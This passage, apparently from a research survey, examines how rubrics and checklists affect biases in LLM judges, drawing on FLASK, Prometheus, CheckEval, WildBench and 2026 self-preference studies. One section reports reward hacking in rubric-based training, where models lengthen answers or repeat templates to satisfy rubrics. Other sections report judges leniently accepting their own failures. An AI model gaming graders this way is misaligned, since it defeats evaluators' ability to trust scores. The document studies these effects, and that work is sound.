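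The researchers defined 12 skills, including factuality, logical correctness, completeness, conciseness and readability. For each of 1,740 instructions, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most. It then scored an answer from 1 to 5 on each skill, using a reference answer and a rubric that described every score. It explained its reasoning before giving each score. For the 89 hardest instructions, the researchers also tried a rubric of up to five questions written for that instruction, and GPT-4 still answered each question with a score from 1 to 5.

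On 200 instructions answered by four chatbots, the skill scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.680 with human scores, compared with 0.641 for one overall score from GPT-4. Part of this gain may come from the method of comparison. People had scored each skill separately, so the researchers used the overall score for every skill, and a single number can't reflect differences between an answer's factuality and its readability.

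The reference answer mattered more than the division into skills. Without it, the correlation of the skill scores fell to 0.516, well below that of the overall score, which did have a reference answer. Removing the rubric lowered the skill scores' correlation only to 0.646.

Ye and colleagues tested whether finer criteria would reduce verbosity bias. They had GPT-3.5 make its own answers to the 89 hardest instructions wordier while keeping the content, and counted how often GPT-4 gave the longer version the same score as the original. The scores matched more often with skill rubrics than with one overall score, and most often with questions written for each instruction. The test excluded completeness and conciseness because length should affect both. That makes the test fairer, but completeness is one of the skills on which padding is most likely to earn points in ordinary use.

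Steady scores aren't necessarily unbiased, since a judge that gave every answer a 2 would pass this test perfectly. The questions written for each instruction produced lower scores overall, and if many answers were already near the bottom of the scale, padding had less room to change their scores. The measure also doesn't distinguish between rewarding the extra words and penalising them.

Ye and colleagues left other biases to future work, but they found that GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's answers over those of Google's Bard on some skills, while people did not. This may reflect self-preference, a bias towards the judge's own model family, which scoring the skills separately evidently did not remove.

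### Criteria planned for each question

The clearest attempt to counter the biases was *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, October 2023). They named position bias, length bias and self-enhancement bias among the problems they wanted to solve. They also wanted to make open models usable as judges, because GPT-4 was expensive, and to avoid writing criteria by hand for every kind of question.

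The method has three steps. First, the judge sees only the question and writes a list of criteria for it. For the Hawaii travel post, these include relevance and clarity, while a coding question might get correctness and efficiency. Second, the judge compares the two answers on one criterion at a time, in separate calls, and scores each answer, for example from 1 to 5. Third, the program adds up the scores or has the model weigh them. The program also runs the usual comparison with the answers in swapped order and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie.

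Saha and colleagues tested the method on the writing questions from MT-Bench. They measured position bias by the conflict rate, and length bias by the share of cases in which people preferred the shorter answer but the judge did not choose it.

| Judge and method | Agreement with people | Conflict rate | Length measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, one verdict | 0.43 | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, one score per answer | 0.45 | 30.0% | 48.9% |
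| LLaMA-2-70B, criteria judged in one call | 0.43 | 43.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, majority of several verdicts | 0.52 | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4, one verdict | 0.59 | 17.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4, Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.62 | 17.0% | 36.8% |

Judging each criterion separately cut LLaMA-2-70B's conflict rate by two-thirds. Nearly two-thirds of that reduction also occurred when the model scored each answer without any criteria instead of naming a winner, but the remainder is still substantial. Judging all the listed criteria in one call helped much less than judging them separately, and it didn't improve agreement with people.

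GPT-4 hardly improved on either bias. The percentages fit a test of 300 comparisons, which would mean that its number of conflicting pairs fell by one. People seem to have preferred the shorter answer in 133 of the comparisons, and GPT-4 failed to choose it in 49 of those, down from 52.

Splitting a judgement into criteria doesn't by itself cancel position bias. If one answer is better by *D* points on each of *k* criteria, and coming first adds *p* points to each of its scores, its total lead is *k(D + p)* when it comes first and *k(D − p)* when it comes second, so the winner still changes whenever *D* is smaller than *p*. The criteria can reduce conflicts between the two orders by averaging out random error, or by giving the judge a narrower question that order influences less. The results don't show which happened with LLaMA-2-70B.

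The evidence on length is weaker than that on position. The length measure also falls when a judge becomes more accurate, and in every row of the table it is within about six percentage points of the judge's overall rate of disagreement with people. For LLaMA-2-70B, disagreement fell from 57% to 45% while the length measure fell from 54.9% to 39.1%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from better judging in general. Saha and colleagues suggested that using several criteria could reduce length bias in particular, because length can count as at most one of them, but they acknowledged that length bias is hard to measure in isolation.

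The study tested for self-preference only indirectly, by checking whether its method made GPT-4 agree with people more often on pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.54, the same gain as on the writing questions as a whole. This shows that GPT-4 judged these pairs slightly better, but not that it favoured its own answers less.

### A description for every score

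A judge may give an answer a 3 without a clear standard for how a 3 differs from a 4. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, October 2023) used rubrics that each define one criterion and describe what earns each score from 1 to 5. The user can supply any criterion, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to a boss.

Kim and colleagues wanted an alternative to GPT-4 as a judge because GPT-4 was closed, changed without users' control and could cost over $2,000 for one round of evaluations. They had GPT-4 expand 50 handwritten rubrics into 1,000, then write 20,000 instructions and 100,000 answers with feedback and scores. They used this material to train Prometheus, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Prometheus receives the instruction, answer, rubric and a reference answer, and writes feedback before its score.

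On 45 answers, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. None of these answers were to mathematics or coding questions. On a broader set of answers to MT-Bench questions, Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.473.

The researchers tried to prevent two biases through the training data rather than the rubric. They kept the answers about equally long at every score so that the judge would not learn to associate length with quality. They also included 20,000 answers for each score to prevent what they called decision bias, apparently a tendency to give some scores more often than others, which is close to score-scale compression. Their main experiments measured agreement with people and with GPT-4, so they don't show how well either precaution worked.

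Describing each of the five whole-number scores may make them clearer, but the scores still produced ties. In one test, Prometheus had to score two answers separately and identify the one people preferred, with no ties allowed. To avoid ties, the researchers sampled its scores at a temperature of 1 until one answer scored higher.

As in *FLASK*, the reference answer contributed at least as much as the rubric. Kim and colleagues trained smaller versions of their judge with one component missing and tested them on new rubrics. The correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.847 for the full version, 0.745 without the rubric and 0.626 without the reference answer.

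### Yes-or-no questions

#### InFoBench and disagreement between people

A checklist narrows the judge's decision further. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, January 2024) divided 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. If even one review has two sentences, the answer to the latter is "no".

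The score is the share of all requirements that a chatbot meets:

*score = requirements met / total requirements*

Instructions with more requirements have more weight in the score. A chatbot that meets all three requirements of one instruction and four of the eight in another scores 7/11, or 64%, although the average of its scores on the two instructions is 75%.

Qin and colleagues wanted to make scores easier to interpret and to reduce disagreement between evaluators, especially over answers that meet only some of the requirements. They had three experts grade five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist. The researchers converted both sets of grades into pairwise verdicts and measured agreement between the experts with a multi-rater version of kappa. Agreement was 0.284 with the overall scores and 0.532 with the checklist.

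The checklist may have benefited from being used second. Qin and colleagues collected the overall scores first so that the checklist would not influence them, so the experts were already familiar with the answers when they used the checklist. The gain was also in human grading. In a separate comparison, GPT-4's answers to the checklist questions matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, against 84% for crowdworkers. Neither experiment tested any of the four biases.

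#### CheckEval and disagreement between judges

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, first released in March 2024) addressed a different kind of disagreement, in which two judge models often gave the same text different scores even when both correlated reasonably well with people. Lee and colleagues blamed vague criteria and five-point scales on which neighbouring scores have no clear meaning. They also came close to naming score-scale compression as a target, citing evidence that models have trouble telling good texts apart on such scales.

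People first divide a broad quality into parts, so fluency might be divided into grammar, completeness and readability. They write a few yes-or-no questions for each part, and GPT-4o adds variations and removes unsuitable or redundant questions. The judge then answers the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Lee and colleagues put several questions in each prompt because a pilot test had found no noticeable benefit from asking them separately. That differs from the result for LLaMA-2-70B above, but Saha and colleagues had the judge compare two chatbot answers, while Lee and colleagues had it check one text.

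Across 12 judge models, agreement on news summaries rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 with *G-EVAL*'s prompts to 0.48 with the checklists. On replies in conversations, it rose from 0.06 to 0.45. The gain on replies was smaller by Fleiss' kappa, which treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, and which rose from 0.34 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues reported that the change from five-point scores to yes-or-no answers did not account for all of the improvement.

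For all 12 models, the checklists also raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings of the summaries. The gain was 0.18 for GPT-4o but only 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo. This comparison used one *G-EVAL* score per text, without the probability weighting that *G-EVAL* had used to counter bunching, so it doesn't show that checklists separate texts better than probability weighting does.

A list of 20 yes-or-no questions allows 21 different scores, compared with five on the usual scale. This helps distinguish good texts only if some questions are hard enough that some good texts fail them. If every good summary gets 20 "yes" answers, they all tie at the top score of 1. Lee and colleagues noted a related problem with long texts, where a single yes-or-no answer can't show that the first half is coherent and the second half is not.

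### One padded answer, graded two ways

A checklist can prevent padding from raising an answer's score, even if it wasn't designed to. For example, in the repetitive-list test's question about the central dogma of molecular biology, the padded answer only adds two reworded definitions to the original.

Suppose the original deserves 8 out of 10, and the padded answer deserves 7.5 because it wastes the reader's time. A single-score judge that adds one point for length gives them 8 and 8.5, so the padded answer wins. The table shows how the two answers would score on an invented five-item checklist.

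| Question | Original answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it explain what the central dogma is? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it name transcription and translation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it say who named the dogma? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it free of factual errors? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it avoid repeating itself? | Yes | No |
| Score | 5/5 | 4/5 |

The padded answer gains nothing on the first question, because the original already gets a "yes" and explaining the dogma twice can't add a second one. The third question guards against Claude-v1's mistake of crediting only the padded answer with naming Francis Crick, since a judge that has to look for the name in each answer should find it in both.

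The first four questions remove the reward for padding but don't penalize it, so with those alone the answers would tie at 4/4. The padded answer loses because the checklist's writer thought to include the fifth question. *CheckEval*'s published example for the naturalness of a reply includes a question about unnecessary repetition, but it is one of eight, so a reply that fails it loses an eighth of the score.

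Verbosity bias can still affect a yes-or-no question when it is unclear whether the answer being judged meets the requirement. Let *m* be how well an answer meets a requirement, from 0 to 1, and suppose an unbiased judge says "yes" when *m* is above 0.5. If length adds 0.1 to the judge's impression, the verdict changes only when *m* is between 0.4 and 0.5. This is unlikely when the requirement is to name Crick, because whether an answer does so is nearly always clear and *m* will be close to 0 or 1. It is more likely when the requirement is sufficient detail, which is often borderline.

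If the checklist asked about detail instead of repetition, the judge might answer "no" for the original and "yes" for the padded answer, which would then win 5/5 to 4/5. That one verdict is worth a fifth of the total, about twice the single-score judge's bonus of one point in ten. A short checklist with a vague question can therefore reward padding more than a single score does.

Real checklists contain vague questions too. One, from *InFoBench*, is whether a questionnaire is helpful for hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues pointed out that people find it hard to agree on what "helpful" means. Their benchmark also focuses on what an instruction explicitly requests and does not assess truthfulness. It has no general equivalent of the fourth question in the table, so an answer could meet every requirement and still contain false statements.

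### Checklists combined with a length penalty

For *WildBench* (June 2024), Lin, Deng and colleagues collected 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations with chatbots and wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each. The checklists were meant to make judgements easier to interpret and less ambiguous, and the team did not rely on them to control length. For a request to write a long essay about the G20 summit, the checklist covers whether the essay exceeds the requested 1,200 words and whether it includes ancient Indian historical references.

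GPT-4 Turbo receives the checklist, describes the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and then gives one overall score from 1 to 10. Unlike in *InFoBench* and *CheckEval*, no formula computes the score from the checklist questions. In the example above, a judge could find that both answers meet the same requirements and still give the padded one an extra point.

Lin and colleagues also subtract 5 from each score and double the result, which they say helps to differentiate models, though answers with equal scores remain tied.

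Removing the checklist lowered the correlation between WildBench's scores and Chatbot Arena's ratings from 0.925 to 0.905. The comparisons with the Arena covered only 14 models, so this is a small difference. It also concerns rankings of models and doesn't show how the checklist affected any particular bias.

The length penalty applies to a second format, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline's and rates it much better, slightly better, slightly worse, much worse or tied. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters, the result becomes a tie. This is simpler than the regression behind length-controlled win rates, but it discards slight wins even when the extra length is useful. It also doesn't correct for padding that persuades the judge an answer is much better.

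Lin and colleagues chose a limit of 500 characters because it produced the highest correlation with the Arena's ratings. The penalty changed the correlations only slightly, raising Pearson from 0.973 to 0.976 and lowering Spearman from 0.978 to 0.974. They also argued that WildBench was robust to length bias because two Llama models with equally long answers ranked 5th and 33rd. But a judge biased toward long answers could also rank them that far apart, since it would give both the same bonus.

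Lin and colleagues combined checklist questions from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with the stated aim of countering self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. One model writing alone might list exactly the things it tends to include in its own answers, and using a second model makes this less likely. However, GPT-4 Turbo still judged the answers and could favour familiar wording. The researchers found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large produced very similar rankings as judges, which is some evidence against a large self-preference but not a direct test.

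Later methods relied more on models. In October 2024, Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, which generates a checklist from the instruction. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes these checklists as a way for language models to improve themselves. By March 2026, *AutoChecklist* had combined such methods in one software library, with interchangeable components for generating, refining and scoring checklists.

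### Stated aims and measured effects

The table compares the methods from reference-guided grading to WildBench. "Stated aim" means the researchers said they wanted to counter the bias, and "measured effect" means they reported a test of it, however limited. *FLASK*, *Prometheus*, *InFoBench* and *CheckEval* mainly grade one answer at a time and so avoid position bias between answers. The table marks them "neither" for position bias because the researchers did not present avoiding it as a purpose of their criteria.

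| Method | Position bias | Verbosity bias | Self-preference | Score-scale compression | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-guided grading | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Errors in grading mathematics |
| *FLASK* | Neither | Measured effect | Neither | Neither | Interpretability |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Stated aim and measured effect | Stated aim and measured effect | Stated aim, tested only indirectly | Neither | Unreliable judges and the cost of GPT-4 |
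| *Prometheus* | Neither | Stated aim, through training data | Neither | Stated aim, through training data | Dependence on GPT-4 and custom criteria |
| *InFoBench* | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Interpretability and disagreement between people |
| *CheckEval* | Neither | Neither | Neither | Stated aim, in part | Disagreement between judge models |
| *WildBench* | Neither | Stated aim, through the length penalty | Stated aim, through checklists from two models | Neither | Interpretability and less ambiguity |

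## Do rubrics and checklists remove the biases?

In theory, a checklist judge should avoid all four biases. If it sees one answer at a time, no answer comes first. If it can only reply "yes" or "no", its scores can't bunch on a numeric scale. If each question concerns a specific requirement, such as whether the answer names Francis Crick, length and familiar style should have little influence on the verdict. The points about order and scale are true by definition, but each rules out only one form of the bias it addresses. Only testing can show whether specific requirements weaken verbosity bias and self-preference.

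### The order of scores and criteria

A rubric that describes five scores is a list of options, and a judge may favour an option because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models scored each chatbot answer, story and news summary ten times, with the scores listed in a different order each time. Each score appeared in each place twice, so a judge that always gave a text a 4, regardless of the order, would choose each place 20% of the time.

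On the news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. All the judges had the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depended on the model.

The bias remained when the rubric had only two options. Xu and colleagues measured it with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 if a judge chooses every place equally often and 1 if it always chooses the same one. With two options, *V* is the difference between the shares of choices each place receives. The judges' averages ranged from 0.035 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.172 for Gemma 3 27B. A *V* of 0.172 corresponds to choosing one place about 59% of the time and the other 41%. Five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with five.

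This is weaker evidence against checklists than it may seem. The two options were descriptions from a longer rubric, presumably those of the worst and best scores. A middling answer fits neither, so the order of the options can easily affect which one the judge picks. Order is much less likely to affect a judgment about whether an answer names Crick.

The order of the scores also affected which answer won. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once by their scores under the standard order and once by their average scores over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties. Scores under the standard order are nearly always whole numbers, so several answers can share first place, and averaging separates them. That would help explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38%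 of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found that moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A checklist that puts several questions in one prompt, as *CheckEval* does, might have the same problem, although the study tested numeric scores rather than yes-or-no answers.

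#### Relabelling the scores

Small changes to a rubric's layout can also change many individual scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five scores in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed 16% to 28% of its scores, depending on the layout change and the dataset, and Qwen3-8B changed up to 46%.

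Most of the changes were small, and they did not always make the judge worse. GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.16 to 0.34 points on average. On BiGGen-Bench, the Spearman correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the descending order and to 0.595 with the random one. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.509 to 0.522 with the descending order but fell to 0.483 with the random one. Adding a reference answer labelled as a 5 changed even more of GPT-4o's scores, about 46%, but improved its agreement with people. A high rate of changed scores therefore shows that a judge is sensitive to its prompt, but not which prompt is better.

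### When the judge nearly always says yes

Yes-or-no verdicts can cluster on "yes", much as numeric scores can cluster on 7 or 8. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers had 12 models answer the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. The same 12 models then judged whether each answer met each requirement, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the program's.

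The answers met about 90% of the requirements, so a judge that always replied "yes" would have been right about 90% of the time. The judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%, and ten of the 12 did no better than always replying "yes". Gemma 3 4B was 89% accurate but accepted 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of those by models from other families. GPT-5 accepted only 21.9% of its own failures and 14.9% of those by models from other families.

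A judge that overlooks most failures gives good and bad answers the same score, which is score-scale compression without a numeric scale. This happened on IFEval. When a judge failed to score the worse of two answers below the better one, it had given them equal scores 88% to 99% of the time and had rarely reversed their order.

### Self-preference with objective requirements

Pombal and colleagues wanted to know whether judges overlook their own failures more readily than those of other models. For each judge and each model it graded, they calculated a false acceptance rate:

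*F = failed requirements that the judge marked as met / all failed requirements*

They then compared the judge's rate for its own answers with its average rate for models from other families:

*self-preference ratio = F for the judge's own answers / average F for unrelated models*

A ratio of 1 means the judge overlooks its own failures as often as other models' failures, and a ratio of 2 means it overlooks its own twice as often. Leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio, because it raises both rates.

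Besides IFEval, the researchers used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, treating each of their 5,685 tests as a requirement that a program meets or fails. They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. In the table, a dagger marks ratios that differ significantly from 1. The middle columns show how often each judge accepted failed tests on LiveCodeBench.

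| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench: own failures accepted | Others' failures accepted | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54† | 1.16† |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03† |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08† | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.10† |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17† | 0.80† |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34† | 0.71† |
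| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21† | 0.96† |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.06† |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30† | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12† |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97† | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15† | 1.54† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71† | 0.90† |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78† | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are statistically significant. GPT-5 has the highest ratio, 1.47, because it accepted 7 of its own 32 failures. If it had accepted 5, the ratio would have been 1.05. The LiveCodeBench evidence is stronger, with 8 of the 12 ratios significantly above 1.

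#### GPT-5's ratio of 20

GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench is so high partly because GPT-5 almost never accepted other models' failures. It accepted 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%), but an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The 36-point difference is large, but dividing by such a small number makes it look even larger. Llama 4 Maverick's rates differed by 20 points and GPT-oss-120B's by 17, yet their ratios were 1.34 and 5.97. A judge that accepts half of other models' failures can't have a ratio above 2 even if it accepts all of its own, so ranking judges by this ratio would be a mistake.

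Models that program better may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. In the groups that were harder to grade, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. They also checked only the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, and GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to accept its own failures as Claude's.

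Even this comparison can't establish favouritism, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. As with the mathematics problems that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined, GPT-5 may simply misunderstand a problem both when writing its program and when grading it. The confidence interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is also probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the tests were independent, but each problem has about 32 tests on average, and a judge misled by one program is likely to accept many of its failed tests.

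#### Separate verdicts or separate answers

Splitting a judgement into requirements did not reduce self-preference much by itself. Pombal and colleagues gave nine open judges the same requirements in different formats on IFEval. The judges assessed the requirements one by one or all together, gave the answer a single overall fraction such as 2/3, or picked the better of two answers. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in the other formats. It was about as strong with one overall fraction as with separate verdicts, and slightly stronger when judges saw one requirement at a time than when they saw the whole list.

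This suggests that grading answers separately helps more than grading requirements separately. The researchers suspected that a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when it is next to a competing one. However, every format included the list of requirements, so the experiment didn't compare a checklist with the overall-impression scoring that single-score judges used in 2023.

#### Subjective criteria in HealthBench

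HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by people. The criteria range from medical accuracy to the tone of a reply, and no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. To measure the effect on scores, they took the difference between each judge's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove general leniency.

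GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, the largest such shift. Authorship doesn't explain all of that shift, since six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. But Gemma 3 4B also overrated the two larger Gemma models, by 8.5 and 5.8 points, which looks like a preference for its own model family.

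The reference is uncertain. It included a verdict from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, which may share some of GPT-5's preferences. Without that judge, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5's answers 1.9 points above the reference, so they may have deserved some of the extra credit.

Four judges had ratios significantly below 1 on HealthBench, meaning they graded their own answers more harshly than others'. They included the two Llama models, both of which had favoured themselves on LiveCodeBench. A judge's self-preference on one task therefore poorly predicts its self-preference on another, even when both use yes-or-no criteria.

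Judges were also more prone to self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, but not on criteria about following instructions. The size of the effect is very uncertain. For communication, having written the response multiplied the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict by an estimated 6.5 relative to criteria with no stated theme, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38.

### Longer answers can meet more requirements

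A checklist can keep a judge from rewarding repetition, as with the padded answer about molecular biology, but the judge can still favour long answers because they cover more. Most checklist items check whether an answer contains something, so adding text can turn a "no" into a "yes" but rarely a "yes" into a "no".

Asking for more detail can raise a rubric score. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 406 clinical questions with prompts for a concise, ordinary or detailed response. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length, and the researchers added a length-adjusted score. They cautioned that the prompts had changed the answers' content as well as their length.

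*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows why a correlation between length and score can mislead. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was typically 0.60 to 0.74 for each of six rubric judges. But two models had almost equal average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's. The researchers concluded that the judges gave higher scores to answers that covered more of the criteria, which longer answers to the same question usually did.

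That conclusion fits the data, but a comparison between two models doesn't hold quality constant. If the model with the longer answers was slightly worse, a bonus for length could have offset that. A stricter test would be to pad the same answers without adding anything relevant to the rubric, as *FLASK* tried to do in 2023.

Length had almost no effect on scores in *NoeVera* (2026), which also used rubrics. Adjusting the scores for length moved them by less than 0.01 and left every ranking unchanged. Some of today's judges may not need a checklist to avoid favoring longer answers, since *Reliability without Validity* audited judges without one and found almost no verbosity bias.

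#### Training on rubric scores

A small advantage for length can grow when developers train a model to score well on a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model through such training as its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent. The researchers noted that longer answers also make more claims, each of which could be false. The findings about length and criteria are correlations, so they don't prove that the rubric caused the growth.

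Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores wrote answers averaging 364 tokens, down from 683 before training. Training with human-written rubrics also shortened answers, to an average of 425 tokens. The researchers warned that a model can write short answers and still exploit a rubric, for example by repeating a template that satisfies it.

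### Agreement with people

A checklist could make a judge more accurate overall even if it doesn't remove a particular bias. *CheckEval* found closer agreement with human ratings for all 12 of its judges, but later results are less encouraging.

Soumik gave five judges a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the rubric changed their agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the rubric lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5% and changed the other judges' by at most two points.

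Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of checklists in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight judges, from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judges compared 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar and scored 250 *InFoBench* answers from 1 to 5, repeating each judgement ten times.

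The researchers suspected that judges need a checklist only when they are unsure, so they also tried using one selectively, on cases where a judge's repeated verdicts without a checklist had disagreed. In pairwise comparison, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, but in single-answer grading it made no significant difference in any of the 48. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

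When comparing two answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, even though checklists are best known as a way to grade one answer at a time.

Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at checklists that had moved a small Qwen judge's scores further from human scores. They removed the questions one at a time, and in about 40% of cases the scores moved closer to the human ones. But they judged more than 85% of a sample of the questions whose removal helped to be usable, and many matched questions that people had written for the same task. People may not have applied the requirements in these questions when they gave their overall scores. If so, a judge could follow the checklist correctly and agree less with people.

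In both studies, as in *WildBench*, the judge considered the criteria but was then free to choose its final verdict, so it could still reward length. This may be why Soumik's combined method increased the preference for padded answers in four of the five judges. *CheckEval* instead calculated the score from the share of checklist questions answered "yes", so the judge gave no separate verdict that could be biased. The poor results of 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence against using a checklist as advice to the judge, but weaker evidence against calculating the score from it.

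### Remedies

#### Several judges

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. Pombal and colleagues had the largest judge from each of five families vote on every requirement, then calculated the same ratio for the majority verdict. The table compares each judge's own ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for the same model's programs.

| Model | Ratio as its own judge | Ratio with the panel as judge |
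|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

The panel significantly reduced the ratio for every model except Qwen. On IFEval, where most judges had shown little self-preference, none of the reductions was significant.

GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 is probably not all self-preference. A majority of five needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families must have accepted each failure that the panel overlooked. GPT-5's failures were evidently harder for other judges to spot too, which also explains part of its original ratio of 20. Gemma 3 27B's failures were evidently easier to spot, since the panel overlooked them less than half as often as those of unrelated models. Gemma itself overlooked both about equally often, so its ratio of 1.03 may conceal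 some self-preference.

A panel can't correct mistakes that its members share. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that every model had failed, the judges still agreed more than they would by chance, so they tended to accept the same failures. The analysis the researchers cite also doesn't support their conclusion that accurate judges were the main reason panels reduced self-preference. It predicted the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the panel's own ratio, and groups of more accurate judges had higher averages.

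#### Dropping disputed criteria

Disagreement between judges can identify criteria that lead to self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference after they removed the requirements on which the judges disagreed most. But those may be the hardest requirements and the ones that best distinguish strong models, and more answers would tie without them. Having people decide the disputed cases would keep the information these requirements provide. Wang and colleagues did something similar in 2023, when they had people decide the comparisons on which GPT-4 seemed least certain.

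#### More reasoning

Extra reasoning made judges somewhat more accurate on IFEval but did not reduce self-preference. GPT-5's self-preference ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort. With explicit reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise even as a judge becomes more accurate, if it overlooks fewer failures by other models but its errors on its own answers fall more slowly.

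#### Shuffled options

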